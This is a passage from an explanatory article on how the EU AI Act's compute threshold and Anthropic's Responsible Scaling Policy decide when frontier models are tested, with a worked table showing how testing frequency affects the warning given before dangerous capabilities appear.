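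The second problem has attracted more attention. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice say on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face the extra duties. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

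The AI Act requires the European Commission to update the compute threshold when necessary, and the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. Raising it would exclude weaker models, but would also make it easier for an efficient, capable model to stay below it. The Act's recitals, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, call for supplementing the threshold with capability benchmarks.

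Developers' own rules rely more on capability. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) commits the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed. If it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

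The timing rule doesn't set a multiple of training compute, so it can cover gains from better methods and post-training. But Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly", and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the reports still largely rely on self-reporting. Anthropic also says in the policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, so the first entry in its forecast, the task and scoring rule, is partly blank.

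Under the EU's Code of Practice, providers run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life and reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*.

### What frequent testing catches

Testing often reduces how far a forecast has to reach. Suppose that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and that a model now passes the 50-component task 0.17% of the time. If growth is steady and nothing else changes, the pass rate at the next test depends on the interval:

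| Time until the next test | Increase in compute | Pass rate at the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 times | 0.6% |
| 6 months | 2.2 times | 1.5% |
| 12 months | 5 times | 6% |
| 17 months | 10 times | 14% |

If testers ran 1,000 attempts every three months, they would probably see about six passes at the next test, long before the model could do the task reliably. They wouldn't need to know how many components the task has. Testing once a year would give less warning, and a 6% pass rate could already be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise a success.

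In practice, compute doesn't grow this smoothly. If a developer's next model uses ten times the compute of its last one, testing every three months gives no results for the compute levels in between unless the developer also tests snapshots during training. Even then, the model could still learn a missing component between two tests, however close together they are. In that case, frequent testing limits how long the new ability goes unnoticed but gives no warning before it appears.

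Testing also finds only the capabilities that somebody tests for. Anthropic's policy, for example, addresses AI that could automate research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, its evaluations of this threat cover only AI research, because Anthropic considers progress there easier to assess and thinks the field suits current models' strengths. That is a sensible place to start, but those evaluations could miss a model becoming unexpectedly good at weapons research.

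Finally, a model can become more capable after it has passed its tests. In the earlier example, one model's success rate rose from 15% to 60% with no further training when it could use a thousand times as many tokens. Better tools or fine-tuning by a customer could have a similar effect. A trigger based on training compute would miss most of this. Pinsent Masons reported that, under preliminary EU guidance from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's systemic-risk model takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It also reported that the AI Office knew of no modification that large.

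Rules based on time are better suited to gains from better elicitation. Anthropic's regular reports must cover every model it has publicly deployed, so the company can use each report to retest old models with the best tools and largest token budget now available. The earlier result applies only to the elicitation that the testers used.
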